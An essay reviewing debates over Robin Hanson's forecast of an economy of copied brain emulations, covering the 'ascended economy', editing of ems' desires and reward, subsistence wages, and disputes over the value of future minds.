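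Sotala thought people might lose storytelling, friendship and even separate identities in the same way. People currently cannot merge their minds, rewrite their desires, hand all their thinking to outside programs or copy the best workers. He took the last two limits from Bostrom's 2004 paper. If technology removed only one of these limits, the result might still be recognisably human, but he thought removing enough of them would leave nothing human.

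The experiment is good evidence that a replicator can lose abilities it no longer uses. But Spiegelman supplied the RNA with everything it needed, so it could lose nearly all its abilities. An em would still have a job to do, and the experiment cannot show which human traits that job would leave unused.

Sotala saw the outcome as a catastrophe, and copying workers as one of several routes to it. He was more pessimistic than Alexander about preventing it. He doubted that Bostrom's singleton would work, and expected humanity to vanish eventually, possibly within his lifetime.

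### A battery company without people

In his 2016 review of *The Age of Em*, Alexander explained how an economy might lose its people one group at a time, using the example of a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve human life, the workers want to support their families, and the chief executive wants a big yacht. At the end of the chain, a mother buys a car to take her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but everyone connected with it wants something besides profit.

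The company then replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with a program that evolves new battery designs, and its chief executive with a superintelligent program that runs businesses. Each change makes it more profitable. Next it loses its human shareholders and gets its money from banks that lend only to increase their own value. Finally it loses the mother who bought the car and instead makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials to other companies.

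If this happened everywhere, automated banks would lend to automated companies that sold only to one another. They would build mines, roads and factories, and perhaps spread into space. The economy would be growing by present measures, but Alexander called it "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless". He compared it to a strategy game in which players use resources to build weapons, then use them to conquer territory that holds more resources.

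This is the ascended economy, an idea Alexander took from Nick Land, though he warned that he might have misunderstood him. Alexander thought it would be a bad outcome and said that Land does not. Alexander counted Hanson's economy as an early stage of it because the workers there, though still human minds, have lost their biological bodies and the ability to have children in the normal way.

Many readers doubted that an economy could work without human customers, so Alexander wrote a follow-up, *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He imagined one company that uses steel to make mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. If they traded only with each other, they could eventually fill the universe with steel and robots, even if no one else wanted either.

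But Alexander was not sure such a loop would ever start. The first companies have to sell to humans, and later ones can sell to those companies, so every company ultimately serves some human want. Nobody would have a reason to pay for a loop that served none. Likewise, if companies own other companies, humans should still be the owners at the end of the chain, though he asked his readers whether this was right.

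An economy could still drift away from serving human wants by accident. If a hundred layers of companies stood between a mine and the nearest human customer, and each supplied something slightly different from what the next needed, the mine might end up doing something no human had any use for. Alexander mentioned two pricing programs that accidentally raised the price of a book on fly genetics to more than $20 million. This shows that programs can stop reflecting what people want, but it falls far short of an economy that can sustain itself without customers. The follow-up therefore makes the strict version of the ascended economy, with no human owners or consumers, look less likely than the review did.

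An economy with a few very rich human owners would still have no human workers, and it could look almost as strange. If it grew much faster than the human population, an enormous amount of production would serve a few billion people. Alexander joked that they might order glacier water from Pluto.

### Editing desire, attention and reward

Alexander described a spectrum from the present world to the ascended economy. Ems with leisure time fall somewhere between the two, and ems without it are closer to the ascended economy. He noted that Hanson expected ems to keep some leisure and some desires unrelated to work, but thought Hanson wasn't very sure of this or much troubled by the possibility that they wouldn't.

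Copying could make leisure rare even if nobody edited the ems. In one of Alexander's examples, an employer lets one em take a holiday every day. Each morning the employer makes a thousand copies of it, works them for twenty-four hours and then deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays and starts work cheerfully, but at any moment 99.9% of the company's ems are working.

Alexander accepted Hanson's assumption that people could make only small changes to an em's mind. He thought many would resemble the effects of psychiatric drugs, which doctors already use without understanding the whole brain. In an em, a change could act on one small region with no side effects on the body. Researchers could test it on thousands of copies of the same person and use a saved file to restore any that died. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the complete control over minds he had imagined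 in 2014.

Sexual desire might be the easiest thing to remove. Hanson wrote that ems might suppress it because sex takes time and attention and ems do not need it to reproduce. He suggested that they might have a switch to turn it on and off, and thought many of the most productive ems might accept such a change. Alexander pointed out that a high enough dose of Paxil, an antidepressant, can already do much the same to a human. He expected employers to start using the equivalent for ems almost immediately.

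He also expected employers to give every worker the equivalent of a permanent stimulant. Adderall and modafinil help people concentrate but can be addictive or unhealthy. Employers would worry little about either problem if the worker had no body and could be restored from a saved copy. Alexander feared that ems would then be physically unable to let their minds wander at work. If the em in Davis's poem started thinking about philosophy, its employer could increase the dose instead of ending it. Alexander assumed that constant concentration would be productive and did not consider whether some jobs need a wandering mind.

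The most serious change would affect the brain's reward centres. Stimulating these directly to produce pleasure, known as wireheading, requires surgery in a human but might take one line of code in an em. Alexander was surprised that Hanson had written a whole book about ems without using the word "wireheading". An em that controlled its own reward could be as happy as it liked, and it would hardly matter whether it had any leisure. If its employer controlled the reward instead, the employer could make the em want to do any task it was given.

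Hanson expected little slavery among ems, because he thought the rule of law would be strong and slaves would be less productive than free workers. Alexander replied that a slave is much freer than someone whose employer controls what they find rewarding. He did not think public disgust would prevent such control, because even if 99% of people refused to work under those conditions, employers could make as many copies as they wanted of the 1% who agreed.

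With all these changes, an em might never think, or want to think, about anything except its current task. Alexander saw "almost no interesting difference" between a world of such ems and the ascended economy. The ems would still look vaguely human, but their thinking and its results would be no different from a machine's. He was not sure what it would mean to call them conscious, since they would do nothing interesting with their consciousness. At best, if employers used the reward switch generously, the ems would come close to hedonium, a hypothetical form of matter that produces as much pleasure as possible.

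The work that ems do doesn't by itself show what their lives are worth. Two workers can produce the same output while one is delighted and the other terrified, and neither has to resemble a machine that feels nothing. Alexander partly accepts this when he makes the comparison with hedonium, which would be worth having if pleasure is what matters. Edited ems would be as worthless as machines only if a conscious life needs something more than pleasure, such as friendship, curiosity or varied thoughts. Many people believe that it does, but this is a claim about value that no fact about brain editing could establish.

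### A milder verdict

Alexander ended his review less gloomily than the passage about editing. He nearly wrote that Hanson's future was probably less horrible than the one people should expect, but decided he was not sure. An ascended economy might contain no conscious thought, or only minds in a permanent state of reward. He thought one could treat it as morally neutral with "a certain amount of horror-suppressing".

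Biological humans might survive alongside this economy, at least for a while. He imagined them living very comfortably on their investments in enclaves somewhat like Amish communities, undisturbed by the economy around them. He thought this would be slightly worse than a future with superintelligent AI that shared human values, but "much better than we have any right to expect".

In 2014, Alexander had thought such an enclave impossible. He called Hanson's view crazy and humanity's prospects in this kind of economy "pretty doomed". In *Meditations on Moloch*, he wrote that rats competing to fill an island do not set aside a reserve where a few of them can make art, and that competition would not leave humans even one galaxy. By 2016, he still thought the economy itself would be pointless, but he had accepted Hanson's reasons for thinking it might leave humans alone.

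Hanson's reasons are mostly about property. Rich ems might be reluctant to seize human wealth because somebody could later use the same excuse to seize theirs. Retired ems, like humans, would live slowly on their savings, and they might have enough political influence to protect both groups. These reasons weaken as ems lose their human traits. A fully edited worker would not care about retirement, and an ascended economy would have no retired ems to defend anyone's savings.

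Alexander was more worried about this in *Ascended Economy?*. Automated companies would have only the ethics that somebody had managed to program into them, and governments would find them hard to control. His example was an automated version of Uber that took payment in Bitcoin and rented its own computing power. The police could arrest its programmer but could not shut the service down without also arresting every driver and passenger. A more intelligent company might destroy humanity to increase its share price, if other automated companies could replace humans as investors. The most hopeful outcome he could think of was that these companies would agree on laws to protect economic growth, and that those laws might forbid killing all humans.

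The claim that the economy would be morally neutral is also incomplete, because Alexander mentioned minds that feel nothing and minds that are constantly rewarded, but not minds that are conscious and miserable. An employer who controls an em's reward centres might find punishment cheaper or more effective than pleasure. Bostrom's treadmill describes that case, and human enclaves would not make it any less bad.

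Alexander did not expect any of this to happen quite as he described it. In the review, he compared Hanson's ems, who still fall in love and take holidays, to the human pilots in *Star Wars*, who are there because audiences want relatable characters, even though drones would make more sense. He expected AI nothing like a human to arrive instead, and thought that if ems did come, employers would edit them until they were no longer human in any useful sense. In the follow-up, he added that superintelligence would probably appear before anyone could build a whole economy around automated companies.

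### Other views of the same future

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, replied to *Meditations on Moloch* soon after it appeared. In *Moloch*, Armstrong (2014) doubted that competition has to destroy everything people value. Sometimes a competitor can win by doing extremely well in one respect, but sometimes it also has to reach a minimum standard in others. Politicians gain votes for their appearance, for example, but may also need some sensible policies to win. He added that people can punish bad behaviour when they have better information. If a coffee grower uses a pesticide that makes customers ill, journalists can report it and the grower will lose business.

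Armstrong thought the em's fate in Davis's poem was tragic partly because it was still human enough to be curious, and died because of it, and partly because it had once been a person. He suggested that further editing might remove both problems. Engineers might copy useful parts of a human mind, without harming the original, and connect them into a worker without consciousness. Humans and humanlike ems could own these workers and live on what they produced. He thought this would be morally no different from using machines today.

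These "sacrificial ems", as he called them in his title, are close to the workers Bostrom and Alexander feared. Armstrong thought an economy run by them would be harmless as long as conscious beings still owned them and enjoyed the proceeds, and that this would take only a little coordination. A reader replied that if competition is intense enough, anyone who spends resources on something other than competing is more likely to lose. That would include an owner who spends money on a good life.

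Peter McCluskey, who writes the Bayesian Investor blog, was much less worried about the em economy itself. He wrote in his review of *The Age of Em* that most of Hanson's ems seemed comfortable enough. He questioned whether they would be poor, since one could equally describe them as richer than people today but with high living costs. He thought it mattered whether their wages were 50% above subsistence or only 1%, and he thought Hanson was hinting at the higher figure. A worker earning that much could afford some of the habits that Alexander expected competition to remove.

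McCluskey wanted people to consider how comfortable they should be with Hanson's scenario and how they could improve on it. He did not treat it as a catastrophe or consider what would happen if employers could edit ems as freely as Alexander expected. He found Hanson's reasons for thinking that small changes to ems would make little difference "somewhat plausible", but doubted they would convince many sceptics. He called the book too conservative to deal with the longer-term future, in which stranger kinds of minds might be in charge.

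Anders Sandberg was most concerned about that later period. In his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he agreed with Alexander that Hanson's economy might soon turn into something much more radical, and called the ascended economy potentially more terrifying than a world of ems on subsistence wages. He described the outcomes in Bostrom's 2004 paper as "essentially axiological existential threats" (axiology is the philosophical study of value), and the ascended economy could produce some of them.

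Sandberg therefore treated the em economy as a possible route to catastrophe rather than as a catastrophe in itself. He did not say how likely catastrophe was, and he warned that nobody yet had good tools for analysing such futures, since mainstream economists mostly study the economy that exists. He suggested starting from Hanson's scenario and looking for the smallest changes in its assumptions that would completely change the result. For example, he asked what it would take to make lives precious in a world where anyone can copy them.

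## Robin Hanson's answer: hard-working descendants are not a loss

Hanson did not accept that the lives he had forecast would be a disaster. In his reply to Alexander, *Alexander on Age of Em* (2016), he noted that Alexander agreed with nearly all the book's claims about what would happen if cheap ems came next. They disagreed about how likely this was and how good the result would be, questions on which Hanson claimed less expertise. He mostly argued that his critics already valued lives much like an em's, and he offered no theory of what makes a life good.

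### Poor, but comfortable and free

Hanson's ems earn little but live in comfort, and he relied on this when defending their low pay. In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, he wrote that they would be poor only in the sense that they would have to work many hours to survive. Alexander's *Book Review* adds that there would be no dirt or cockroaches, hardly any petty crime and little unemployment. Ems with free time would have a huge choice of entertainment, and most of the others would be copies of people who like hard work and do not miss leisure.

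One reader replied to Hanson that luxury can give only so much pleasure. Another thought ems who cared about their surroundings would lose out to ems who concentrated on the job. Hanson agreed that the surroundings could not be too distracting but said they could still be luxurious. That seems right, since an employer would gain little by making a virtual office ugly.

Hanson objected to Bostrom's comparison of poor workers with slaves. A reader asked him what the difference was, since poor people can seldom travel, often do work they hate, and have sometimes had worse housing than slaves. Hanson answered that most poor people in history were not employees. A peasant could be as poor as a slave and still decide how to spend the day. An em would be less independent than a peasant, because it could not produce its own computing power and would have to keep earning money to pay for hardware.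 But if the law let it leave a bad employer, it would still have an important freedom that a slave lacks.

The same reader thought technology could now give everyone abundance. Hanson replied that this would require strict limits on population growth, which would mean abundance for those who already exist and the worst possible poverty for those who do not exist yet. He sees low wages as partly a trade-off for letting many more people live. Someone who thinks nobody is harmed by never being created will not accept that nonexistence is a kind of poverty.

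### The workaholics people admire

Hanson thought Alexander valued leisure so highly that he could not see people absorbed in their work as human, conscious or morally important. He found this ironic, because Alexander had a demanding full-time job as a psychiatrist and wrote long, careful essays on many subjects, which seemed to leave him little time for leisure. If only leisure gave life value, most of Alexander's own life would have none. Hanson thought there would be demand in an em economy for many copies of Alexander "pretty much just as he is".

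He made the same point about people in general. The people society most respects and celebrates tend to be workaholics, so he could not believe that most people would see no value in ems who worked just as hard.

Hanson's answer is a good one to anyone who thinks a life full of work is worthless. But people often admire workaholics for what they achieve, and may admire a composer's music without thinking the composer lived well. Alexander's essays are also awkward evidence for Hanson, because Alexander wrote them on top of his job and they look like something a person does for its own sake, the kind of activity Bostrom feared competition would remove.

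Alexander worried most that employers would edit ems until they could think only about their current task, a harsher case than the one Hanson was defending. Hanson replied that he could not see thoughtless workers being the most productive in the early em era, partly because breaks and wandering thoughts help people work well. That is a forecast about what employers would do, and if it were wrong, comparing ems with admired workaholics would not show that the edited ems had good lives.

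### Foragers and farmers

Hanson explained Alexander's reaction with a distinction he had been developing since 2010. Foragers, or hunter-gatherers, lived in small mobile bands. In *Staying Like Foragers* (2026), he says they had no social classes and settled problems by talking until they agreed. When they felt safe, they became playful, with more music, dancing and jokes.

Farming required different behaviour from foraging. In *Fear Made Farmers*, a 2010 post reprinted in his collection *Our Past*, Hanson argued that most of the changes were unnatural to foragers and that greater self-control helped make them possible. Farmers lived under empires and elites that owed their position to tradition and power. Hanson thinks industry later made people rich enough to return partly to forager ways. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases him as saying that people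 today are extreme farmers at work, where they accept hierarchy and obey orders, and foragers at home, where they enjoy travel, art and freer sex lives.

Hanson placed Alexander on the forager side, as someone who dislikes civilisation moving away from the values of its earliest ancestors. He thought Alexander did not see a larger population, more comfort and longer lives as enough compensation. Hanson described the usual forager view as the belief that people must coordinate to stop dangerous competition from undermining shared human values. Alexander and Bostrom both wanted something close to this, so the label fits Bostrom too.

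In 2026, he tried to test the historical part of this theory. He asked three language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods since 1400, and to score each change as a move towards forager ways, towards farmer ways, or neither. Of the changes they could classify, 89% of those in the last century were towards forager ways, compared with 59% and 65% in the two centuries before that, and 37% from 1400 to 1726. Because the same models chose and scored the changes, the results may mostly reflect how the models applied the two labels.

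Even if the history is right, it does not show that leisure is unimportant, because every value has a history, including the farmer's respect for hard work. But the theory does make it harder to treat today's balance of work and leisure as a permanent part of being human, since many generations lived by a different one.

### Parents tempted to disown their children

Hanson's best-known appeal to his critics is a comparison in *On Disowning Descendants*, published by January 2015. Parents sometimes disown a child who has betrayed their values. Hanson accepts that this can make sense, but thinks the parents should first study the child's life and opinions carefully. If a son refuses to fight in a war or takes a job with a cigarette manufacturer, his parents should ask whether patriotism or opposition to smoking is one of their core values, or only an opinion they picked up in support of something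 that matters more to them.

He then applied this to whole eras. Foragers often criticised the farmers who lived near them, and farmers criticised industrial life. Many were surely tempted to disown descendants who took up those ways. Hanson thinks people today would advise them to look closely at those descendants first, and he asks his readers to do the same with the next era by trying to see it as its typical residents would, finding out what those residents enjoy and take pride in, and listening to their criticisms of the present. He adds that the new era might contain far more beings who think their lives worth living, and might be much better at preventing the extinction of civilisation.

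Hanson accepts that some people may study such a future and still want to disown their descendants. To them he writes, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong." He also grants that people who fight to prevent this future may be right that doing so keeps them true to their core values. He repeated most of this advice in *The Age of Em*. In his reply to Alexander, he said he was offering no long-term assurances and that it was reasonable to worry about what people would lose.

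The comparison is inexact because a child already exists and may suffer if its parents disown it, whereas people deciding whether to allow mass copying would not be abandoning anyone. Hanson's remark about the poverty of those who do not yet exist suggests he would give this difference little weight.

### Defending values one knows to be local

Alexander quoted the advice in his review and attacked a kind of reasoning that infuriated him. Some people reason that their ancestors would have hated racial equality, open sexuality and secularism, and that their ancestors were wrong, so they approve in advance of whatever values come next. Alexander thought they found this easy only because they imagined values slightly more progressive than their own.

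Alexander gave the example of a science fiction story set in a fairly ordinary future of starships and aliens, except that rape was legal and people regarded opposition to it as bigotry. Readers were angry with the author for even imagining it. Alexander concluded that people stay cheerful about changing values by refusing to consider the changes they would hate, and that these are the only changes worth worrying about.

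Alexander gave Hanson credit for describing a future that would upset even these people, but was not sure he deserved credit for being calm about it. Ems would have plenty of food, little crime and full employment, but so do the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions people to be content. Alexander admitted that earlier generations would have been horrified by the present, and that if happiness is all that counts, it is hard to object to ems who love working eighteen hours a day because someone selected them for it. Even so, he wanted to be able to call his values "provincial and arbitrary" and still defend them no matter what.

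The story is a good reply to anyone who approves of all future values, but Hanson had only asked people to examine those values before judging them. The future in the story also has victims, whereas an em's love of drafting contracts does not hurt anyone. Some future values clearly deserve rejection, but the story does not show that devotion to work is one of them.

Alexander's alternative, defending his own local values, is consistent, but his ancestors could have done the same. If they had succeeded, his values would never have become common. He can still be glad that they failed, because he judges the past by his current values. But he cannot give an em, or anyone else who does not share those values, a reason to adopt them.

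### Can a contented em be a reliable witness?

Hanson's advice to consult the residents would be less useful if employers had chosen them for being satisfied, though that would not make their satisfaction false. A hospital that hires only people who enjoy nursing gets nurses who enjoy it. Bostrom doubted that employers would want cheerful workers at all, but if they did and selected ems who enjoyed their work, the ems' pleasure would be real and would count in favour of their lives. If employers cared only whether ems worked hard and said they were happy, the ems' reports would be much weaker evidence, because a frightened em might say the same.

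A contented em would have a harder time showing that its life lacks nothing important. If an employer searches through millions of people for one who does not miss having a family, the em it chooses will say that family life is no great loss, whether or not that is true. Nobody will have copied the people who disagree. The child in Hanson's comparison has not been selected this way, so its parents have more reason to trust what it tells them.

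Ems copied from adults would remember human life, including its holidays and friendships, so they could compare it with life as an em. Farmers' children could not make a similar comparison because they had never lived as foragers. But employers would have chosen which people to copy, so the ems' judgments might not be representative.

Hanson could fairly reply that evolution and upbringing have shaped people today to accept their own way of life. That should make his critics less sure of their judgement, but it does not make the ems' judgement more reliable.

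### What Hanson has said since

Lantz paraphrases conversations after the release of ChatGPT in which Hanson pressed the AI researcher Katja Grace to say which values she wanted to preserve. Someone might not mind a favourite song disappearing if people still liked hip hop, or hip hop disappearing if they still liked music. They might even accept the loss of music if people enjoyed something equally complex and skilful. Hanson saw no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace replied that people have a reason to preserve whatever they do value. Hanson thought it was neither feasible nor fair to control what descendants become, since people now choose for themselves.

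The writer Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed with Hanson about the past. He thought an average ancient Greek, after the initial shock, would like much about the modern world and might come to approve of changes such as the end of slavery. Hanson listed things the Greek would still dislike, including neglect of the gods, the family line and the elderly. If Mowshowitz is right, past changes in values turned out well partly because earlier people could have learned to accept them. That would offer little reassurance about ems whose employers had edited them far beyond the human range.

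In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), Hanson applied his argument to AI in response to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. As Hanson reads them, they think that joyful minds are rare and that nobody can predict from a mind's training what it will later want, so future AIs would probably have little value. He objected that, by this reasoning, any descendants changed by training or selection, including human ones, would probably have little value too. He thought joy was probably common, and that culture also makes human desires quite changeable.

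A reader of *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* answered that a good engineer can change an engine without ruining it, but random changes to the blueprint will ruin it. Changes to ems would fall somewhere between the two, because employers would choose them deliberately, but to raise output rather than to make the ems happy.

Hanson now also worries about what he calls cultural drift. He thinks humanity's norms change quickly today, with too little competition between cultures to weed out harmful changes, and he expects falling birth rates to eventually halt innovation. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he suggests that ems or AIs might solve this problem because they would face much stronger competition. He still thinks people should accept changes in digital minds' values, provided these are roughly as large as the changes humans would have gone through without digital minds. Editing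 a worker's mind to remove everything except the job might not meet that condition.

In the same essay, Hanson gives a harsher picture of life on subsistence wages, writing that digital minds "could succumb to poverty, disease, and war" as easily as people did several centuries ago. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier promise of a life without hunger or sickness, and one reader asked why a virtual world could not easily prevent disease. Perhaps he means that whole communities of ems could fail even if their members were comfortable until then, but he does not explain. He also fears that humans might effectively enslave digital minds, so the freedom he stressed earlier is less secure than it seemed.

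In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson hopes people will let capitalism shape the cultures of AIs and ems, without protecting or fearing them too much. A reader asked why humans should want AI cultures to become more adaptive when the obvious adaptation would be to do without humans. Hanson returned to people's hostility towards AI in September 2026, in the post *Don't Other AIs*.

Hanson still thinks people should accept descendants whose values differ from theirs. He used to say that his main job was to help people see those descendants clearly, but he now thinks that if digital minds could end cultural drift, that would be a reason to prefer them. In *Staying Like Foragers* he admits that the return to forager ways created the intellectual world he has loved all his life. But he now believes that those ways are helping to bring civilisation down, and that less forager-like societies,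 such as ones descended from today's Amish, will probably replace it. This gives him a new reason to welcome competition, but it does not answer Alexander, who never doubted that the most competitive minds would survive and asked whether their lives would be worth anything.

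## Would copied workers earn only enough to keep running?

Hanson, Bostrom and Alexander disagree about what a life spent working would be worth, but they all expect copied workers to earn very little, for the same reason. As long as a copy earns more than it costs to run, somebody can profit by making another, which competes with the old ones and lowers everyone's pay. Copying stops when one more copy would earn only enough to cover its costs.

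### Why pay falls to the cost of the hardware

In his 1994 essay, Hanson explained this with an em who works as a contract lawyer. She does not particularly want copies of herself, but someone offers to pay for one. She might agree if she thinks the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living. If lawyers earn much more than that, she might agree even if the copy starts life in debt for its hardware. Even if most ems turn down such offers, pay falls to about the lowest wage that any of a few capable lawyers will take, as long as those few keep accepting and cannot agree among themselves to stop. Many other lawyers then lose their jobs, even though there are more lawyers than before.

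Suppose clients spend a total of $200,000 a day on contract lawyers, however many there are, and running one em costs $20 a day in hardware, power and cooling. If there are a thousand lawyers, each earns $200 a day, and an investor who pays to run one more em as a lawyer can make a profit of almost $180 a day.

| Number of lawyers | Daily pay | Daily cost of running an em | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
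| 1,000 | $200 | $20 | $180 |
| 4,000 | $50 | $20 | $30 |
| 10,000 | $20 | $20 | $0 |
| 10,000, after hardware halves in price | $20 | $10 | $10 |
| 20,000 | $10 | $10 | $0 |

When hardware gets cheaper, the lawyers briefly have $10 a day to spare, which makes copying profitable again. Copying continues until there are 20,000 lawyers. Clients now get twice as much legal work for the same money, but each lawyer is as poor as before. A human lawyer who needs $60 a day for food and rent would have had to leave the profession when it had about 3,300 members.

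Running costs could fall quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. At that rate, the lawyer's $20 would fall to about $1.50 within a year. The cost of running ems might fall more slowly, because engineers would have less freedom to redesign a copied brain to run cheaply than they have with an AI model.

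Pay could stay higher in some jobs. Hanson compared training an em to writing software, where somebody has to recover the initial cost. A trained em's work might therefore sell for much more than it costs to run the em, and a clan might limit its own numbers to keep the price up. Talent alone would earn little extra, because employers could copy the most gifted worker as easily as any other. Hanson makes this point in a passage of *The Age of Em* that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (2016). In the same passage, Hanson says the forecast holds only if enough ems are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs and ems have not organised to avoid competing with one another.

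Hanson admitted in 1994 that few of the people suited to becoming productive ems would currently accept subsistence pay, so wages would stop falling somewhere above the cost of hardware if ems kept typical human values. He expected those values to shift, however, because copying would favour whoever accepted less. Lenders would speed up the shift by seeking out such people, who would be the most likely to repay a loan. But he did not expect ems to become as poor as possible, because those that made copies recklessly would eventually lose out to those that invested their money well, including in rest if it made them more productive. The successful ems would give up only the comforts that did not earn back their cost.

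### Why Malthus seems to have been wrong

Average incomes have risen for two centuries, contrary to what Malthus led people to expect. Bostrom attributes this to people wanting few children and having them slowly. In rich countries, couples often have far fewer than they could support, even where the state would help feed more. Those who want many can have only about one a year, and each takes about fifteen years to mature.

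Copying would remove the delay, and selection would then overcome the reluctance to multiply. Suppose 99 of 100 ems refuse to copy themselves, while the other one and all its copies double in number every week. After seven weeks, the 128 ems willing to copy outnumber the 99 that refuse.

Bostrom argued that a guaranteed income would not keep ems out of poverty if they could copy themselves without limit. Each copy would be entitled to its own income, paid for almost entirely by others rather than by the em that made it. Suppose the number of ems doubles every week while the economy doubles every four weeks, which is extraordinarily fast by present standards. After twelve weeks the economy is eight times as large, but 4,096 times as many ems are claiming an income, so output per em has fallen to about one five-hundredth of what it was. If factories could not build computers that quickly, the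 population would grow more slowly, but ems would still have good reason to fill each new computer with copies.

Settling other planets would only postpone the problem. Even if civilisation spread in every direction at the speed of light, the space it occupied would grow only with the cube of time, and a population that kept doubling would eventually outgrow it.

Katja Grace's summary of Bostrom's book in *Superintelligence 17* mentions that this could be avoided by requiring whoever makes a copy to provide for it, so that the copy has no claim on a common fund. This would protect the savings of ems who chose not to copy themselves. It would do little for wages, because a copy that can support itself by working needs nothing from its parent.

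### Does human history support the premise?

Caplan called the Malthusian model a "colossal failure for centuries" for biological humans, but thought it would apply once people could copy minds like software. The historian Bret Devereaux (2025), in *On the Use and Abuse of Malthus*, explains why it failed. He accepts that general poverty must follow if population grows exponentially, resources grow only linearly and this continues indefinitely, but he thinks all of these assumptions are at least a little wrong. Malthus wrote when death rates in Britain had begun to fall and birth rates had not, and he mistook a temporary surge for a permanent rule. Demographers now expect the world's population to peak at around 10.5 billion later this century, and farmers can already grow enough food for that many people.

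Before industry, populations grew so slowly that a plague, an invasion or a better way of farming often arrived before they reached the limit of their land. Devereaux concludes that "the Malthusian long run is so long that it almost doesn't matter". This is a strong objection to applying Malthus to ancient Rome but a weak one for ems, because their population could double in days, leaving no time to find new ways to support it.

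Another of his points does apply to ems. Two societies might both provide 3,000 calories a day, but people in one have tiled roofs, good pottery and clean water from an aqueduct, while people in the other live in thatched huts and own no pottery. In the basic Malthusian model, these societies count as the same. Living conditions could differ just as much among ems on subsistence wages, and Hanson supposes that they would have splendid virtual homes.

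Falling birth rates are a more direct challenge, since they show that people do not always have more children when they get richer. Bostrom answers that small groups can behave differently and outgrow the rest. His example is the Hutterites, a Protestant sect that opposes birth control. Research from 1953 found that Hutterite women had nine children on average, and in a 2009 essay Bostrom added that the sect had kept growing even though many members leave. He thought that if human living conditions stayed as they are, "Malthus would eventually be vindicated."

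That "eventually" could be a very long time among humans, partly because children can reject their parents' way of life. A copied em starts with all of its original's values, so a clan that liked copying itself would lose fewer members this way. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) also reports experts' reasons for expecting a rapid increase in the number of digital minds. By the time anyone can create one, there will probably be enough computing power to run many, and duplicating them would be cheap. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million of the most advanced AI agents at once, or billions of more efficient ones.

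### Caplan's objections

Caplan accepted the Malthusian part of the forecast but did not expect ems to earn wages. In a longer post on Econlib, he argued that employers would copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life. He expected these ems to be slaves, and asked why their owners would not threaten them with hunger, pain or death. Hanson had written that employers today hardly ever use pain, which suggests that it does not motivate skilled workers well. Caplan replied that employers avoid it because free workers would quit. He thought the fear of execution had powerfully motivated Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit.

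In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson answered that the most productive people he knew were nothing like robots. He had read dozens of articles on what makes workers productive and found none suggesting that docile workers or tortured slaves do best in modern jobs. He added in *Caplan Debate Status* that because the first scans would destroy the brain, the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment as ems or die against their will. Caplan accepted that Soviet and Nazi slaves usually had low productivity, so his case depends on em labour being more like the work of the imprisoned scientists than that of the other prisoners.

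Whether ems would be enslaved or free matters much more for how employers would treat them than for what they would have to live on. Bostrom pointed out that an owner has to buy a slave the same hardware that a free worker on subsistence pay would rent. The main economic difference is whether ems could own property. Hanson expects free ems to accumulate some wealth, so that the human share of income slowly falls. Caplan thinks humans would own everything, including the ems.

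Caplan also called Hanson's forecast of a monthly doubling of the economy his "single craziest claim". He expected zoning laws, shortages of natural resources and many other bottlenecks to get in the way, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. If he is right, factories would build computers more slowly and there would be fewer copies, so each would earn more, though the ems might not keep the money. If there were only enough computers for 5,000 of the invented lawyers, each would earn $40 a day, and investors who wanted to run more of them would bid up the daily rent of a computer until it also reached $40. Of the ems, only those that owned their computers would gain from the shortage.

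### One income for each family of copies

In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, a reader proposed that the law treat an em and all its copies as a single "citizen unit", with a fixed number of votes and a fixed basic income, perhaps a constant fraction of the economy. The unit could make as many copies as it liked but would have to support them from its own share, so reckless copying would impoverish only that unit. This would remove the flaw in Bostrom's guaranteed income, because making another copy would no longer bring in more money from the state.

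Other readers objected that copies grow apart over time, and that one might eventually want to leave and form its own unit. If the law always allowed this, the number of incomes would grow again, and if it never did, some people would spend their lives under the control of relatives who could legally end their lives. The reader who had made the proposal suggested an annual quota for departures, tied to economic growth. Those who missed out would wait in the family or run very slowly until a place came up.

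Another objection was that most ems would belong to units with many members. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 units each get an equal share, and that 99 of them have one member while the last has ten thousand. Then about 99% of ems are poor, even though only one unit is. The proposal would also need someone powerful enough to stop efficient units from taking the others' property, which one reader thought would amount to a singleton.

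The basic income would let a small family live well without working, but it would not raise the market wage. Large families would still sell their labour for whatever covered the cost of another member. Hanson preferred taxing copies to banning them, because without a world government some country would develop uploads anyway. He noted that, if each copy counts as a person, such a tax would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich.

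### What recent economic models predict

Few economists have modelled ems, but several have recently asked what would happen to human wages if machines could do every job. In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers will eventually be able to do all work with a finite amount of computing power, that the supply of computing power will grow without limit, and that markets are competitive. In his model, computers take on all the "bottleneck" work that the economy needs to keep growing, such as producing food and energy. People may keep some other jobs to themselves, perhaps in hospitality or the arts.

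In this model, nobody earns more than it would cost to have a computer do the same work. If A is the value of what one extra unit of computing power can produce, and a worker's most demanding task would take C units, the worker earns at most A × C. Wages therefore stop rising with the economy, and labour's share of total income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 10²⁸ for all of humanity, and that computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴.

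Even so, Restrepo finds that human wages as a whole would be no lower than before. Workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they produce today, so in a competitive market they must earn at least that much on average. The argument fails if land or another resource is scarce, because workers in the zone would have to compete with the machines for it.

Under Restrepo's result, a human and an em could both earn the price of the computing power that their work requires. The human could spend that wage on food, rent and holidays, but the em would have to spend all of it on the computing power it needs to run.

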